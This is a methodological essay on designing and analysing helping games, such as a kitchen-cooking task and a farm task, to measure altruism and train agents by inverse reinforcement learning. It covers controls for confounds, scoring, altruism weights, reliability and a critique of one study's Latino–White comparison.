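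A more direct check is to replay each decision. Starting from the moment before a player helped, a researcher can use a computer player to estimate two scores:

cost of helping = expected score without helping − expected score after helping

The computer player should be about as skilled as the participants. A perfect cook might easily recover from a trip to the bridge that would make an ordinary player finish one fewer soup. If the result is zero or less, helping did not lose the player any points. These cases may still be worth analysing separately, because a player who doesn't help even then may not have understood the game.

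Another check is to make helping impossible in randomly chosen rounds. In the kitchen game, the researchers could close the bridge. Suppose that with the bridge open, players made an average of 0.1 fewer soups per round and gave away 0.5 onions. Each onion would then have cost about 0.2 soups, or two points. This estimate would include the soups lost by watching the other cook, which a replay would miss. However, it would give only an average, and measuring a difference that small would take many rounds.

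Either way, the designer should add up everything a player stands to gain or lose, including time. The Farm Task's base payment works out to roughly four cents for every ten seconds of a half-hour session, and the maximum bonus is about 42 cents a game. If players typically scored a few hundred points and the bonus rose in proportion, the six points they lost by helping were worth a cent or two. If helping ended a game ten seconds sooner, the time saved could therefore have been worth more than the points lost. The kitchen game avoids this problem because every round lasts 60 seconds, whatever the players do.

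Players also need to know what they give up by helping. Massaccesi and colleagues had participants try every level of effort beforehand, so that nobody would turn down a hard squeeze because they were afraid of failing. The kitchen game could include a practice round in which players had to leave an onion on the bridge and could see how long it took. Without that, one player may keep their onions because they overestimate what they would lose, and another may give them away without realising that they will lose a soup.

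Helping in a flat-rate game still takes effort and points, so researchers can test whether players help more after receiving help, or less when the bridge is farther away. They cannot measure how much money people would give up to help. The game also depends on players caring about their score, because giving away something they don't care about is not much of a sacrifice. The kitchen players gave away few onions, which may mean that most did want the points. The repeat that Oliveira and colleagues propose, with pay for each soup, would be a better test if a random half of the participants still received a flat rate. If both halves shared equally often, it would be much less of a concern that helping in a flat-rate game doesn't reduce a player's earnings.

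## Rule out the other reasons people help

A player who gives up points for someone else may be returning a favour or may have misunderstood the rules. Researchers can test these explanations with a control condition, a version of the game that removes one reason for helping and keeps everything else the same. If people help less in that version, some of the original help depended on the reason that was removed, but if they help just as often, it probably mattered little.

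Players who don't help need the same scrutiny, because someone who keeps every onion may be selfish or may never have looked at the other kitchen.

### Returning favours and noticing trouble

*Prosocial Acts Towards AI Shaped By Reciprocation And Awareness* (Hu, Akash and colleagues, 2024) studied both possibilities with a rescue game. The 177 participants collected tokens in a grid of rooms alongside a computer-controlled player, which they knew was a robot. Each player could use only doors of their own colour, and a room's doors swapped colours whenever someone entered. The researchers arranged the colours so that one player got stuck in a room 20 seconds into each 90-second round. The other could free them by walking in, but had to leave their own tokens to do so.

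Over five rounds, the robot got stuck three times and the participant twice, in one of six randomly assigned orders. The robot always rescued the participant, setting off after five seconds. The instructions did not mention that players could get stuck or specify whether the game was competitive.

Participants freed the robot in 45 per cent of the rounds in which they had the chance. When their first chance came before the robot had rescued them, 22 per cent took it, compared with 35 per cent after one rescue and 53 per cent after two. Participants who had just received help also went to free the robot sooner, after collecting about two fewer tokens.

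Those percentages mix the effect of being rescued with the effect of practice, since a player who had been rescued twice was at least in Round 3. Comparing people in the same round removes that problem. In Round 2, 35 per cent of those already rescued freed the robot, against 25 per cent of those not yet rescued. In Round 3, the figures were 53 per cent after two rescues and 44 per cent after one. In both rounds, the players with more rescues were more likely to help, but the groups were small, some with only about 30 people.

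Even these comparisons can't separate gratitude from learning, because a player whom the robot has rescued has also seen how a rescue works. The kitchen game includes a selfish bot in Round 2, which allows a comparison that Hu and colleagues couldn't make because their robot never refused to help.

Participants explained their choices in a questionnaire afterwards. Among those who had helped, the most common reason was returning the robot's favour (41 per cent), followed by the belief that the two were working together (28 per cent). The screen may have encouraged that belief by displaying the two players' combined token total. Anyone trying to raise that total had a reason to free the robot even if they didn't care about the robot. Ten per cent described an emotional connection, and one participant felt bad for the robot.

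Of the people who had not helped, 35 per cent said they had not noticed the robot was stuck, which was the most common reason. Hu and colleagues therefore ran the game again with 164 new people and made the room flash for one second after a player had been stuck for three seconds. It flashed for both players, so that participants would not take it as an order to help the robot. Helping rose to 54 per cent of opportunities, and the number of people who said they had not noticed fell from 26 to four.

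The number of non-helpers who said they were competing fell from 18 to 13. Their share rose from 24 to 32 per cent because there were fewer non-helpers overall, so the rise doesn't mean the flashing made people more competitive.

The flash may have worked partly as a hint that the player ought to do something. The two samples also came from separate studies, so chance differences between them could have contributed. Still, "I didn't notice" nearly disappeared, which suggests that the first version partly measured attention. A researcher who used that version to compare two groups might have mistaken one group's closer attention to the screen for greater generosity.

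To test whether players are returning favours, a designer can measure helping before anyone has received help. Players may also help in the hope of a future favour, as they could in the Farm Task, so the designer can pair them with someone they will not meet again. To test for inattention, the designer can make the need for help obvious in some rounds and ask players afterwards whether they noticed it.

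### Misunderstanding the rules

Most of the evidence on confusion comes from the public goods game, in which several people decide how much money to put into a common pot. In the version that Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) used in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, four players each start with 20 units. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each player receives:

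payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions

A player who contributes one unit gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6. Anyone who wants only money should therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 units instead of 20.

Many people contribute at first and then give less as the game goes on. They may be altruists who become disappointed with their groupmates, or they may have first thought that contributing would make them money and then learned that it doesn't.

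*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) tested the second explanation by having people play with computers, a control similar to the one in Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban's *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*. Players knew that no person would benefit from their contributions, so nobody should have contributed out of kindness. ZME Science, quoting the 2016 paper, reports that only 21 per cent contributed nothing regardless of what the computers did. Half were "conditional cooperators", who gave more when the computers gave more. Researchers had found the same types when people played with other people, and had assumed that the conditional cooperators were fair-minded.

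Players also tended to behave similarly with computers and with people, and those who misunderstood how to make the most money cooperated more. Burton-Chellew and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume players' choices reveal their motives.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin then tried to explain why contributions fall. They randomly assigned groups to see different information after each round, including only their own earnings or only their groupmates' contributions. Altruists need to see contributions to be disappointed by them, while confused players learn more from seeing their earnings. Among 616 participants at a Swiss university, contributions fell about 1.7 percentage points per round faster when people saw only their earnings. That adds up to a difference of roughly 14 points from the first round to the ninth, which supports the explanation that confused players were learning.

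Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) dispute how much cooperation is due to confusion. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, they repeated the comparison with computers but required participants to answer a quiz correctly before playing. By their measure, no more than 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. They conclude that concern for others plays a crucial role when people play with each other, and suggest that social norms may explain why people contribute when playing with computers.

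Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 per cent of the players in one of Wang's two studies still got a different question wrong. The question was whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but players might think it does if they believe their own contribution can influence the others within the round.

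Wang and colleagues had said that question was not directly relevant to whether players misunderstood the game. They instead gave players a specific amount contributed by the others and asked how much to contribute for the greatest personal benefit. A player could learn to answer "nothing" to this question without realising that the answer is the same whatever the others contribute. Some of the 74 per cent may have misread an abstract question, but the figure is hard to reconcile with nearly everyone understanding the game.

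Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with an easier quiz, so they can't show that the quiz removed confusion. Players in Wang and colleagues' study also gave substantial amounts to computers. If social norms explain those gifts, as Wang and colleagues suggest, people give out of habit or a sense of what is proper even when nobody gains. The same norms could explain some of what they give to people.

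In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some of their 93 participants outright that contributing nothing would earn them the most, and explained why. These people still contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 points over ten rounds, against 9.1 among those with standard instructions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The explanation also did not significantly change how well people answered questions about the game, so it may not have cleared up much confusion.

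*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reports that confusion doesn't necessarily inflate estimates of cooperation, and that simple learning can't reproduce the pattern of contributions that researchers attribute to conditional cooperators.

The computer experiments show that people sometimes give even when no other person can benefit. This does not rule out an altruistic motive, because a player can misunderstand how the pot works and also care about the people who share it. Maxwell Burton-Chellew himself says in an interview with Narain, in *Confusion about money*, that the results "do not necessarily mean that humans are selfish".

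Players make different mistakes in helping games. For instance, a cook might leave an onion on the bridge because they think it earns points. Before play, a designer can ask players who gains from an onion left there. The designer can also include a round in which the second kitchen is empty, to measure how often people leave onions on the bridge by mistake or out of habit.

### The choices a game offers

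A dictator who can only give money or keep it may suspect that the experimenter wants them to give, and may give in order to comply. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined past experiments and found that letting dictators take money changes how much they give, which suggests that some giving depends on being limited to giving or keeping.

The taking option is a useful control because adding it should not make a dictator switch from giving money to giving nothing. Suppose a dictator has $10, the other person has $5, and the dictator gives $1. She evidently prefers that to giving nothing. The experimenter now also lets her take $1. Her two earlier options still lead to the same outcomes, so if her ranking of outcomes is fixed, she should either still give $1 or take the money.

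Researchers can check this without testing anyone twice by randomly assigning people to a game with or without the taking option and comparing what share leave the money as it was. If people's rankings of the options are fixed, adding an option can only draw people away from the others, so that share should not rise. If it does, some people were probably giving to avoid the meanest choice available, and keeping everything was no longer the meanest choice once taking was possible.

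Some people may also avoid any choice at the end of a range. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* discusses an argument by Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues that resistance to extreme strategies can explain cooperation in public goods games. Contributing nothing is an extreme choice, so someone who prefers moderate choices will contribute something. The taking option also helps rule out this explanation, because "give nothing" is no longer at the end of the range.

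In the kitchen game, the bridge has one obvious use, so an idle player may put an onion there because that seems to be what the bridge is for. The designer could let the left-hand cook take onions from the other kitchen as well as give them. A simpler change would be to let players store their own onions on the bridge, so that it would no longer seem meant only for giving.

Labels can have a similar effect. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment in which people contributed less to groups of computers when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". Some players had presumably taken "investment" to mean that they would profit. It would be risky to show players the kitchen researchers' name for the green square, "cooperation bridge", because it strongly suggests what they should do there.

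### Wanting to avoid the request

People may help because refusing would be embarrassing, or because they want to think of themselves as kind. Both motives depend on refusal being the only alternative to helping, so economists test for them by letting people leave.

Suppose a dictator with $10 to divide can instead take $9 and leave, and the other person will never learn about the game. Someone who cares only about money would stay and keep all $10, and someone who cares about the recipient would also do better by staying, because they could keep $9 and give $1. Leaving makes sense for someone who would feel pressured to give more than $1 if they stayed, but doesn't much want to. If many people leave, much of the giving in the ordinary game probably came from that pressure.

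Another test lets players avoid learning how their choice affects the other person. They choose between $7 and $6 for themselves, and can click a button for free to find out which choice is better for the other person. A player who cares how the other person fares has a reason to click. One who takes the $7 without clicking may be avoiding the information so they can tell themselves that the $7 might have been the better choice for both.

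People seem to use uncertainty in this way. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an incentivised online experiment in which people played games with machines. Some were not told who would get the machine's earnings. The institute reports that these people showed little concern for the machine's payoff because they formed self-serving beliefs.

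A helping game could include both tests. Before a round, players could choose between a kitchen with a neighbour and an identical one without, losing a few points if they choose to be alone. The game could also cover the second kitchen with a curtain that players can lift before the clock starts, since during the round they might not look simply because they are busy.

Help that people give under social pressure still counts as altruistic behaviour. But a game in which people are always asked to help will overestimate how much they help when they can avoid being asked, for example by crossing the street.

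### Guessing what the researcher wants

A demand effect is a change in behaviour caused by participants guessing what the experimenter wants. Players who see a struggling neighbour and a place to leave onions may guess that the game is about generosity. Players who know they are training an AI may have another reason to set a good example.

Keeping the purpose vague helps, but participants will still guess at it. Experimenters can also test how much such guesses could matter by telling one randomly chosen group of players that sharing more would do the researchers a favour, and another group that sharing less would. If the two groups share almost the same amount, a weaker, unspoken hint is unlikely to have changed much. If they share very different amounts, the true level of sharing could lie anywhere between the two.

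The same method can put limits on a difference between groups. For the two groups in the kitchen game:

- smallest gap = Latino average when asked to share less − White average when asked to share more
- largest gap = Latino average when asked to share more − White average when asked to share less

In Round 1, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14, a gap of 0.10. If the instructions moved each average up or down by 0.03, the gap without any demand effect would be between 0.04 (0.21 − 0.17) and 0.16 (0.27 − 0.11), so demand effects could not explain all of it. If the instructions moved each average by 0.05 or more, the smallest possible gap would be zero or less, and demand effects could explain the entire difference.

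These limits are deliberately pessimistic, since they allow a hint to make one group more generous and the other less. They also assume that the explicit requests are at least as strong as any hint in the ordinary game, and that players move in the direction requested, though a player who resents being told what to do may move the other way.

### Real people, open bots and disguised bots

The partner in a helping game can be a real person, a bot that players know is a bot, or a bot that they take for a person. A bot gives researchers more control than a person, but it can't benefit from being helped. Researchers therefore need to work out how much of that control they can keep while still having someone who benefits.

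People behave differently when they know their partner is a bot, though not always in the same way. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* reports that people cooperated more with human partners than with computers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In interviews, some participants said they could influence a human's later choices but not a computer's, so part of the difference may have come from strategy rather than concern for the other person.

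*Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* found no significant difference between cooperation with a computer and with a human, though people betrayed a roulette wheel more often than they betrayed a human. Participants were told nothing about how the computer worked and may have treated it as something that could learn and respond. A computer is therefore an imperfect control for social motives, because if people are polite to it, subtracting what they give it from what they give a person will underestimate their concern for the person.

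The rescue game has a similar ambiguity. Players freed the robot in nearly half of their opportunities, although no person stood to benefit. The study had no comparison group that believed the partner was human, so its results don't show how much more often players would have rescued a person.

How much people give a machine also depends on who gets its winnings. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's experiment, some people played a dictator game in which a real human, called a "token player", received whatever the machine earned. This almost doubled people's willingness to share compared with giving them no information. In general, participants showed much more concern for the machine's payoff when they knew a human would receive it than when they knew no human would. Confusion about the rules can't easily explain this, because the machine and the choices were the same. Many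 people evidently cared whether their money reached somebody, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were concerned for that person or following a norm of fair treatment.

Disguising the bot lets researchers keep control while players believe they are helping a person, but it requires deception. The laboratory where Burton-Chellew and Guérin ran their experiment forbids deception, and the researchers told participants so. Such a rule also protects later studies, because participants who learn that experimenters lie about partners may doubt an experimenter who truthfully says that a partner is real or that someone's earnings depend on their choice.

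Deception also fails when people see through it. According to *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*, researchers commonly ask players at the end what they believed about their opponent. They should ask before revealing the truth. It is safer to begin by asking players to describe their opponent, because "Was your partner a bot?" may give them the idea.

A designer can often avoid the deception by telling participants that a program controls the second cook and that a real person receives money for every soup it delivers. Every participant would play with the same program, and giving it an onion would benefit someone. The kitchen game's software would need little change, although the researchers would have to pay the person for each soup. This design would not suit a study of how people respond to another person's visible frustration or gratitude.

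### Which controls the kitchen game had

| Other reason for the behaviour | Control | In the kitchen game |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a favour | Measure helping before players receive any; use a partner who can't repay | Partly: Round 1 came before any help from the bot, but players may have hoped for help later |
| Not noticing the need | Make the need obvious; ask players what they saw | Partly: the bot called for help, but the researchers report no check that players noticed |
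| Misunderstanding the rules | Ask who gains from helping; add a round with nobody to help | Partly: the tutorial covered cooking and delivery but not the bridge |
| Doing the only thing on offer | Add an option to take, or another use for the bridge | No |
| Social pressure or self-image | Let players avoid the request, or choose whether to see the need | No |
| Demand effects | Ask some players to share more and others to share less | No |
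| Doubting that the partner is real | Use a real recipient, or ask players what they believed | No: the bot was disguised, and the researchers did not examine beliefs about it |

Oliveira and colleagues' strongest control is the timing of Round 1. Sharing in that round can't have been repayment for anything the other cook had done, so the difference between the two groups does not come from one group being quicker to return favours.

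The missing controls most affect what we can conclude about motives from Round 1. A player may put an onion on the bridge out of concern for the other cook, to look kind, or because an exclamation mark prompted them to. Even all the controls together would not rule out warm glow. If sharing dropped under one of them, that would show that some players needed an extra reason to act on their concern for each other, not that they lacked it.

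A rival explanation undermines the comparison between Latino and White participants only if it affected one group more than the other. White participants shared about 58 per cent as many onions on average as Latino participants. If players who doubted that the other cook was real kept all their onions, and everyone else shared the same number on average regardless of background, about 42 per cent of White participants would have had to be doubters to produce that difference, even if no Latino participants were. The same arithmetic applies to players who never noticed the calls for help. A gap that large in suspicion or attention seems unlikely, but smaller gaps in both could together explain much of the difference.

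## Turn the play into a score

To compare players, researchers have to reduce a recording of many moves to one or two numbers. They can do this in several ways, and the same play can look generous under one score and stingy under another.

The simplest score is the number of helpful acts, which Osborn Popp and Gureckis used for several of their Farm Task results. This count depends partly on how many chances to help the game offers. For example, players helped more often when a game began with more of their partner's vegetables in the field. Dividing the count by the number of chances gives the share of chances the player took.

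That share still depends on how good the opportunities are. Rushworth and Lockwood had 510 people across three samples watch a film and decide whether to interrupt it for chances to benefit themselves or someone else. People were more willing to interrupt the film for someone else when rewards were generally low than when they were generally high. So two players who each take half their opportunities may not be equally generous if their opportunities differed.

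A third score measures what the helper gives up. In their registered plan, Osborn Popp and Gureckis defined helping as the energy a player spent collecting the partner's vegetables. By this measure, a player who walks ten tiles to collect one turnip scores higher than one who walks six tiles to collect three. The score works poorly for comparing the low-cost and high-cost conditions, because the same ten-tile walk counts as ten units in the first and 20 in the second.

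Researchers can also score the benefit to the other player. This makes sense if they care about results, but it penalises well-meaning players who help badly. For example, a farmer trying to help may pick up the turnip right beside their partner and make the partner walk farther for the next one.

### Onions shared per soup delivered

Oliveira and colleagues divided the onions each player gave by the soups that player delivered. (Their trained agents have a different score, the sharing ratio.) Dividing by soups may seem a fair way to compare fast and slow players, but it mixes skill with generosity. Suppose three cooks each see four calls for help and give one onion:

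| Cook | Onions given | Soups delivered | Onions per soup | Share of calls answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Fast | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Struggling | 1 | 0 | No score | 25% |

The slow cook scores three times as high as the fast one for the same gift. Practice also lowers the score. If a cook gives one onion every round but improves from two soups to three, their score drops from 0.50 to 0.33. So if players got faster between Rounds 1 and 3, those who had received help more than doubled the number of onions they gave, even though their sharing score only doubled.

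Oliveira and colleagues do not explain how they scored players who delivered no soup, and their totals suggest that this could affect the averages they published. In Round 1, the 300 participants put 476 onions on the bridge and 2,482 in their own pots. At three onions a soup, they made at most 827 soups, so overall they gave at least 0.58 onions per soup. But the published averages for the two groups, 0.24 and 0.14, combine to 0.18.

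An average of individual scores can differ from the ratio of the totals, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap this wide. Some players may have given away many onions but delivered none, and so dropped out of the average. Or the published score may be the share of onions given away, since 476 out of 2,958 is 16 per cent. The researchers' published code and data should settle the question.

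The share of calls answered would be a better score for this game, because it is the same for all three cooks in the table. Skill still affects this score somewhat, since a struggling cook may be too busy to answer. A designer could have everyone play one round without a neighbour, then compare people who cook at similar speeds.

### The altruism weight

None of these scores combines what the helper loses with what the other player gains. The altruism weight does. It is the value a player puts on one unit of another's gain, relative to one unit of their own. If *w* is the weight, *b* the benefit to the other player and *c* the cost to the helper, the player helps when:

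*w* × *b* > *c*

Someone who gives up 10 points so that another player gains 30 must have a weight above 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. If they refuse to give up 15 points for the same benefit, their weight is below 15 ÷ 30, or 0.50. Together, the two choices place the weight between 0.33 and 0.50, so the game has to vary how many points the helper must give up.

At the average cost and benefit in the Farm Task (5.9 and 30.5 points), a player needs a weight of only about 0.19 to help, and less if they expect the favour back. The kitchen game recordings do not yet give a weight, because nobody has worked out what each onion cost the giver or was worth to the other cook.

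The formula assumes that people value help in proportion to the good it does. But a player who gives up 10 points and refuses to give up 15 may instead get a fixed warm glow from helping, worth about 12 points however much the other player gains. A designer can test which explanation is right by doubling the benefit to 60 points. A player with a weight above 0.33 would then give up 20 points, while a player with a fixed 12-point glow would still refuse to give up 15.

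Weights can also depend on who is ahead. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, gave 174 Swiss university students a series of choices between two ways of dividing money. They then used a statistical model to sort the students into types, without deciding in advance what the types would be. It found three:

- Strong altruists, about 40 per cent of the students, would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead, and 19 cents when behind.
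- Moderate altruists, about 50 per cent, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind.
- The remaining 10 per cent would pay nothing significant to help, but when behind they would pay 78 cents to make the other person a dollar poorer.

A strong altruist would therefore give up 10 points to deliver 30 when ahead, but not when behind. When Bruhin and colleagues fitted one set of preferences to everybody, they got 33 cents when ahead, which matches none of the three types. In the kitchen game, the cook with the nearby onions will usually be ahead, so their sharing is weak evidence of how they would treat someone who was ahead of them.

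### Allowing for inconsistent choices

Real players are not perfectly consistent. The same person may help at a cost of 13 points and refuse at 11, because they misjudged a distance or stopped paying attention. A logistic choice rule allows for this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a probability:

probability of helping = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ(*wb* − *c*)))

The number λ (lambda) measures how consistently the player follows their weight. If λ is zero, every choice is a coin toss, and if it is very large, the player almost always helps when *wb* is greater than *c* and refuses when it is smaller. A player with a weight of 0.4 and a λ of 0.5 who can give someone else 30 points will help 73 per cent of the time when helping costs 10 points, 50 per cent when it costs 12 and 18 per cent when it costs 15. To estimate the weight, a researcher finds the values of *w* and λ that make the player's actual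 choices most probable.

The most informative choices are those the player finds hard. If a player is perfectly consistent and has a weight between 0 and 1, a researcher could first test a price of 0.50, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Five choices would narrow the range to a width of about 0.03. With an inconsistent player, one careless answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range, so the researcher needs to repeat prices near the point where the player switches.

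If the researcher already knew λ, 16 choices at a cost of 12 would usually give an estimate within about 0.07 of the true weight for the player with a weight of 0.4. At a cost of 6, the same player helps 95 per cent of the time and has a 46 per cent chance of helping all 16 times. If that happened, the researcher would learn only that the weight is probably above 0.20.

The kitchen game's layout is fixed, so what a player gives up by helping varies only with how busy they are. A player who nearly gave away several onions can score zero, the same as one who would never give any.

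### How many choices a stable score needs

A score is reliable if people who score high the first time also tend to score high the second time. Researchers usually report this as a correlation between two sessions. A correlation of 1 means the first session perfectly predicts people's relative positions in the second, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them.

Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, followed American MTurk workers for up to four years, starting with 1,009 people. In the slider measure, people make six choices about dividing points between themselves and a stranger. The researchers combine the average amounts into an angle:

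angle = arctan((average for the other person − 50) ÷ (average for oneself − 50))

A larger angle means more concern for the other person. Many participants had angles near 10 degrees, which correspond to maximizing one's own total, or near 35 degrees, which correspond to maximizing the joint total.

The correlation between angles was 0.79 after one week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Single choices were less stable, with two-year correlations of 0.45 for the dictator game, 0.33 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.26 to 0.57 for the six sliders. People were fairly consistent about whether to consider the other person at all, but less consistent about how much. Some of the change over several years probably reflects real changes in people's attitudes and circumstances, so the one-week correlation is a better guide to measurement error.

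A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, predicts how reliability improves with more choices. If *r* is the reliability of one choice, then:

reliability of *k* choices = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A reliability of 0.79 for six choices implies about 0.39 for one. The formula predicts 0.86 for ten choices and 0.90 for 15. If a single choice had a reliability of only 0.2, it would take 16 to reach 0.80. A designer who wants to compare individuals should therefore plan for at least ten to 15 well-chosen decisions per player, and more if players choose inconsistently in a pilot.

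Each kitchen player placed about ten onions in Round 1, but these do not count as ten separate measurements, because the formula assumes that the errors in different choices are unrelated. A player who misunderstands the bridge will make the same mistake all round. Oliveira and colleagues do not report the reliability of their score. They could estimate it by comparing Rounds 1 and 3 for the half of participants who met the selfish bot, since the average for that half hardly changed.

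If a game can't include enough choices, sorting people into a few types may work nearly as well as scoring them individually. Bruhin and colleagues predicted how 160 of their students would behave in other games. A model with separate preferences for each student predicted slightly better than a model with three types, but it needed 640 estimated numbers instead of 12.

Unreliable scores also weaken every correlation that researchers later calculate with them, such as one between helping in a game and volunteering outside it:

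observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game × reliability of other measure)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.45 for the game and 0.8 for the record of volunteering. The researchers can expect to observe a correlation of only 0.30. They would need about 29 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 85 for one of 0.30. A small study could easily miss a strong connection and conclude that the game predicts nothing.

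### Comparing Latino and White participants

Unreliable scores matter less when researchers compare group averages, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. In the kitchen game, the groups' averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). With samples of 110 and 190 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.65, so the true difference could be quite small or fairly large.

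If the scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.4 would mean the two groups' curves overlapped by 84 per cent. A randomly chosen Latino participant would outscore a randomly chosen White participant 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were the same. These figures are approximate because the scores seem to bunch near zero, and many pairs would tie.

Measurement error in the score may cause some of the overlap. If the score's reliability were 0.45, like that of the dictator game over two years, people's usual level of sharing would differ between the groups by 0.4 ÷ √0.45, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The groups would still overlap by about three quarters.

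The preprint *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* reports in a footnote that a model including gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation explained only 8 per cent of the variance in sharing. This is further evidence that group membership reveals little about individuals.

### The gender make-up of the groups

Women made up 77.9 per cent of the White participants but only 51.8 per cent of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women in Round 1. Part of the difference between the cultural groups could therefore be a difference between men and women. The size of that part is roughly:

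(48.2% − 22.1%) × extra onions per soup shared by men

It is unclear how many more onions men gave than women. Oliveira and colleagues say that men were about 10 per cent more altruistic, but also that this effect was twice the difference between the cultural groups. If men gave 10 per cent more onions, gender accounts for less than 0.01 of the 0.10 difference between the groups. If the researchers mean 0.10 more onions per soup, gender accounts for about 0.03. If men gave 0.20 more, twice the difference between the groups, it accounts for about 0.05, or half.

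Gender is not the whole explanation under any of these readings. This fits the supplementary analysis, where the difference between the cultural groups remained significant after controlling for gender and other factors. Results for each of the four subgroups (57 Latino women, 53 Latino men, 148 White women and 42 White men) would also help.

It is unusual for men to be more generous than women. *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game*, a meta-analysis of 136 experimental conditions, found that women gave significantly more on average, although they gave less than men to close friends. Frei and colleagues also found women more prosocial. The men in the kitchen study may have had more practice with video games, which would have left them more time to watch the other cook. A round without a neighbour would help test this.

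Gender can affect the spread of scores as well as the average. Thöni and Volk report in *Converging evidence for greater male variability in time, risk, and social preferences* that men are more likely than women to have extreme social preferences. The Latino group had more men and more varied scores, but its higher average could also explain the wider spread, because scores that can't go below zero have more room to vary when the average is higher.

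### Planning the number of participants

Oliveira and colleagues chose their sample size using results from the first 100 participants, which showed an effect equivalent to a *d* of 0.36. An estimate from 100 people has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true difference could have been anywhere from almost nothing to twice as large. By the usual formula, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.36 requires about 325 people in two equal groups. With 190 people in one group and 110 in the other, the chance was about 85 per cent.

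The study did detect a difference, so the shortfall matters little now. Anyone repeating it should still plan for a smaller effect, because first estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too high. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.25, they would need about 670 people.

### Where the participants come from

The recruitment website could also contribute to the difference between the groups. About a third of the participants came from sites other than Prolific, but Oliveira and colleagues do not report how many of them were Latino. If most were, a difference between the sites' users could look like a difference between cultures. Comparing only the Prolific participants in each group would be a simple check.

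People on these sites may also have taken part in many similar studies. *Does Experience Affect Fairness, Reciprocity and Cooperation in Lab Experiments?* (Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani, 2016) compared people at the University of Cologne who had been in at least 15 experiments with people who had been in one to five. The two groups did not behave significantly differently in the dictator game or three other common games. The comparison did not include complete newcomers.

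Other evidence is mixed. According to Medda and colleagues, Astrid Matthey and Tobias Regner found that people who had taken part in more experiments gave less, but only when the earlier experiments involved similar games. In Frei and colleagues' study, the average angle fell by about 0.6 degrees a year, which might reflect familiarity with the task, but this change is small compared with the standard deviation of 14 degrees in individual angles. Researchers can ask participants whether they have played a similar game before and check whether one group has more experience than the other.

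Students may also differ from the general public in ways that affect the choice of score. Bruhin and colleagues found no type among their students that disliked both being ahead and being behind. They cite a study by Rudolf Kerschbamer and Daniel Müller in which about two thirds of 3,500 members of a German internet panel disliked both. A single altruism weight would fit such people badly, because the estimate would depend on how often they were ahead.

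## Train an agent on the recorded play

An agent has to learn from a player's moves, which a score reduces to one number per round. Oliveira and colleagues cut their recordings into short stretches, described each moment of play in numbers, and used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer reward functions for different groups of players, which they then compared.

### Cutting the recordings into traces

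A trace is the recorded sequence of game states and actions for one stretch of play. In the kitchen study, a trace starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Oliveira and colleagues chose this stretch because they assumed it would best show the difference between the two groups. They labelled a trace "altruistic" if it ended at the bridge, as 476 of the 2,958 traces from Round 1 did.

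They used the traces to make four training sets:

- Latino: all traces from Latino participants
- White: all traces from White participants
- all-sharing: the 476 altruistic traces, from both groups
- never-sharing: the other 2,482 traces, from both groups

The all-sharing and never-sharing sets are reference points for the other two. Each set groups traces by whether the player shared in that trace, so someone who shared one onion out of ten contributed one trace to the all-sharing set and nine to the never-sharing set.

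What researchers cut from the recorded play limits what an agent can learn from it. Oliveira and colleagues removed every moment in which the player stood still, so the traces don't show whether someone stopped to watch the other cook before deciding. The traces also leave out filling bowls and delivering soups, so they don't show whether a player delivered one fewer soup because of a gift.

Pooling the traces also gives more weight to players who carried more onions. Suppose one player shares six of 12 onions and another shares none of four. Their average sharing rate is 25 per cent, but 37.5 per cent of the pooled traces are altruistic. A designer who wants the agent to represent the average player could give each player's traces the same total weight.

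### Describing the kitchen in 18 numbers

A reward function needs a description of each situation. Oliveira and colleagues used 18 numbers, which they chose by judgement and adjusted after seeing training results:

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| The agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| The direction the agent is facing | 4 |
| The agent's place on the shortest path from the onions to the stove, if it is carrying an onion | 4 |
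| Whether there is an onion on the bridge, in the pot, in the agent's hands and in the other cook's hands | 4 |

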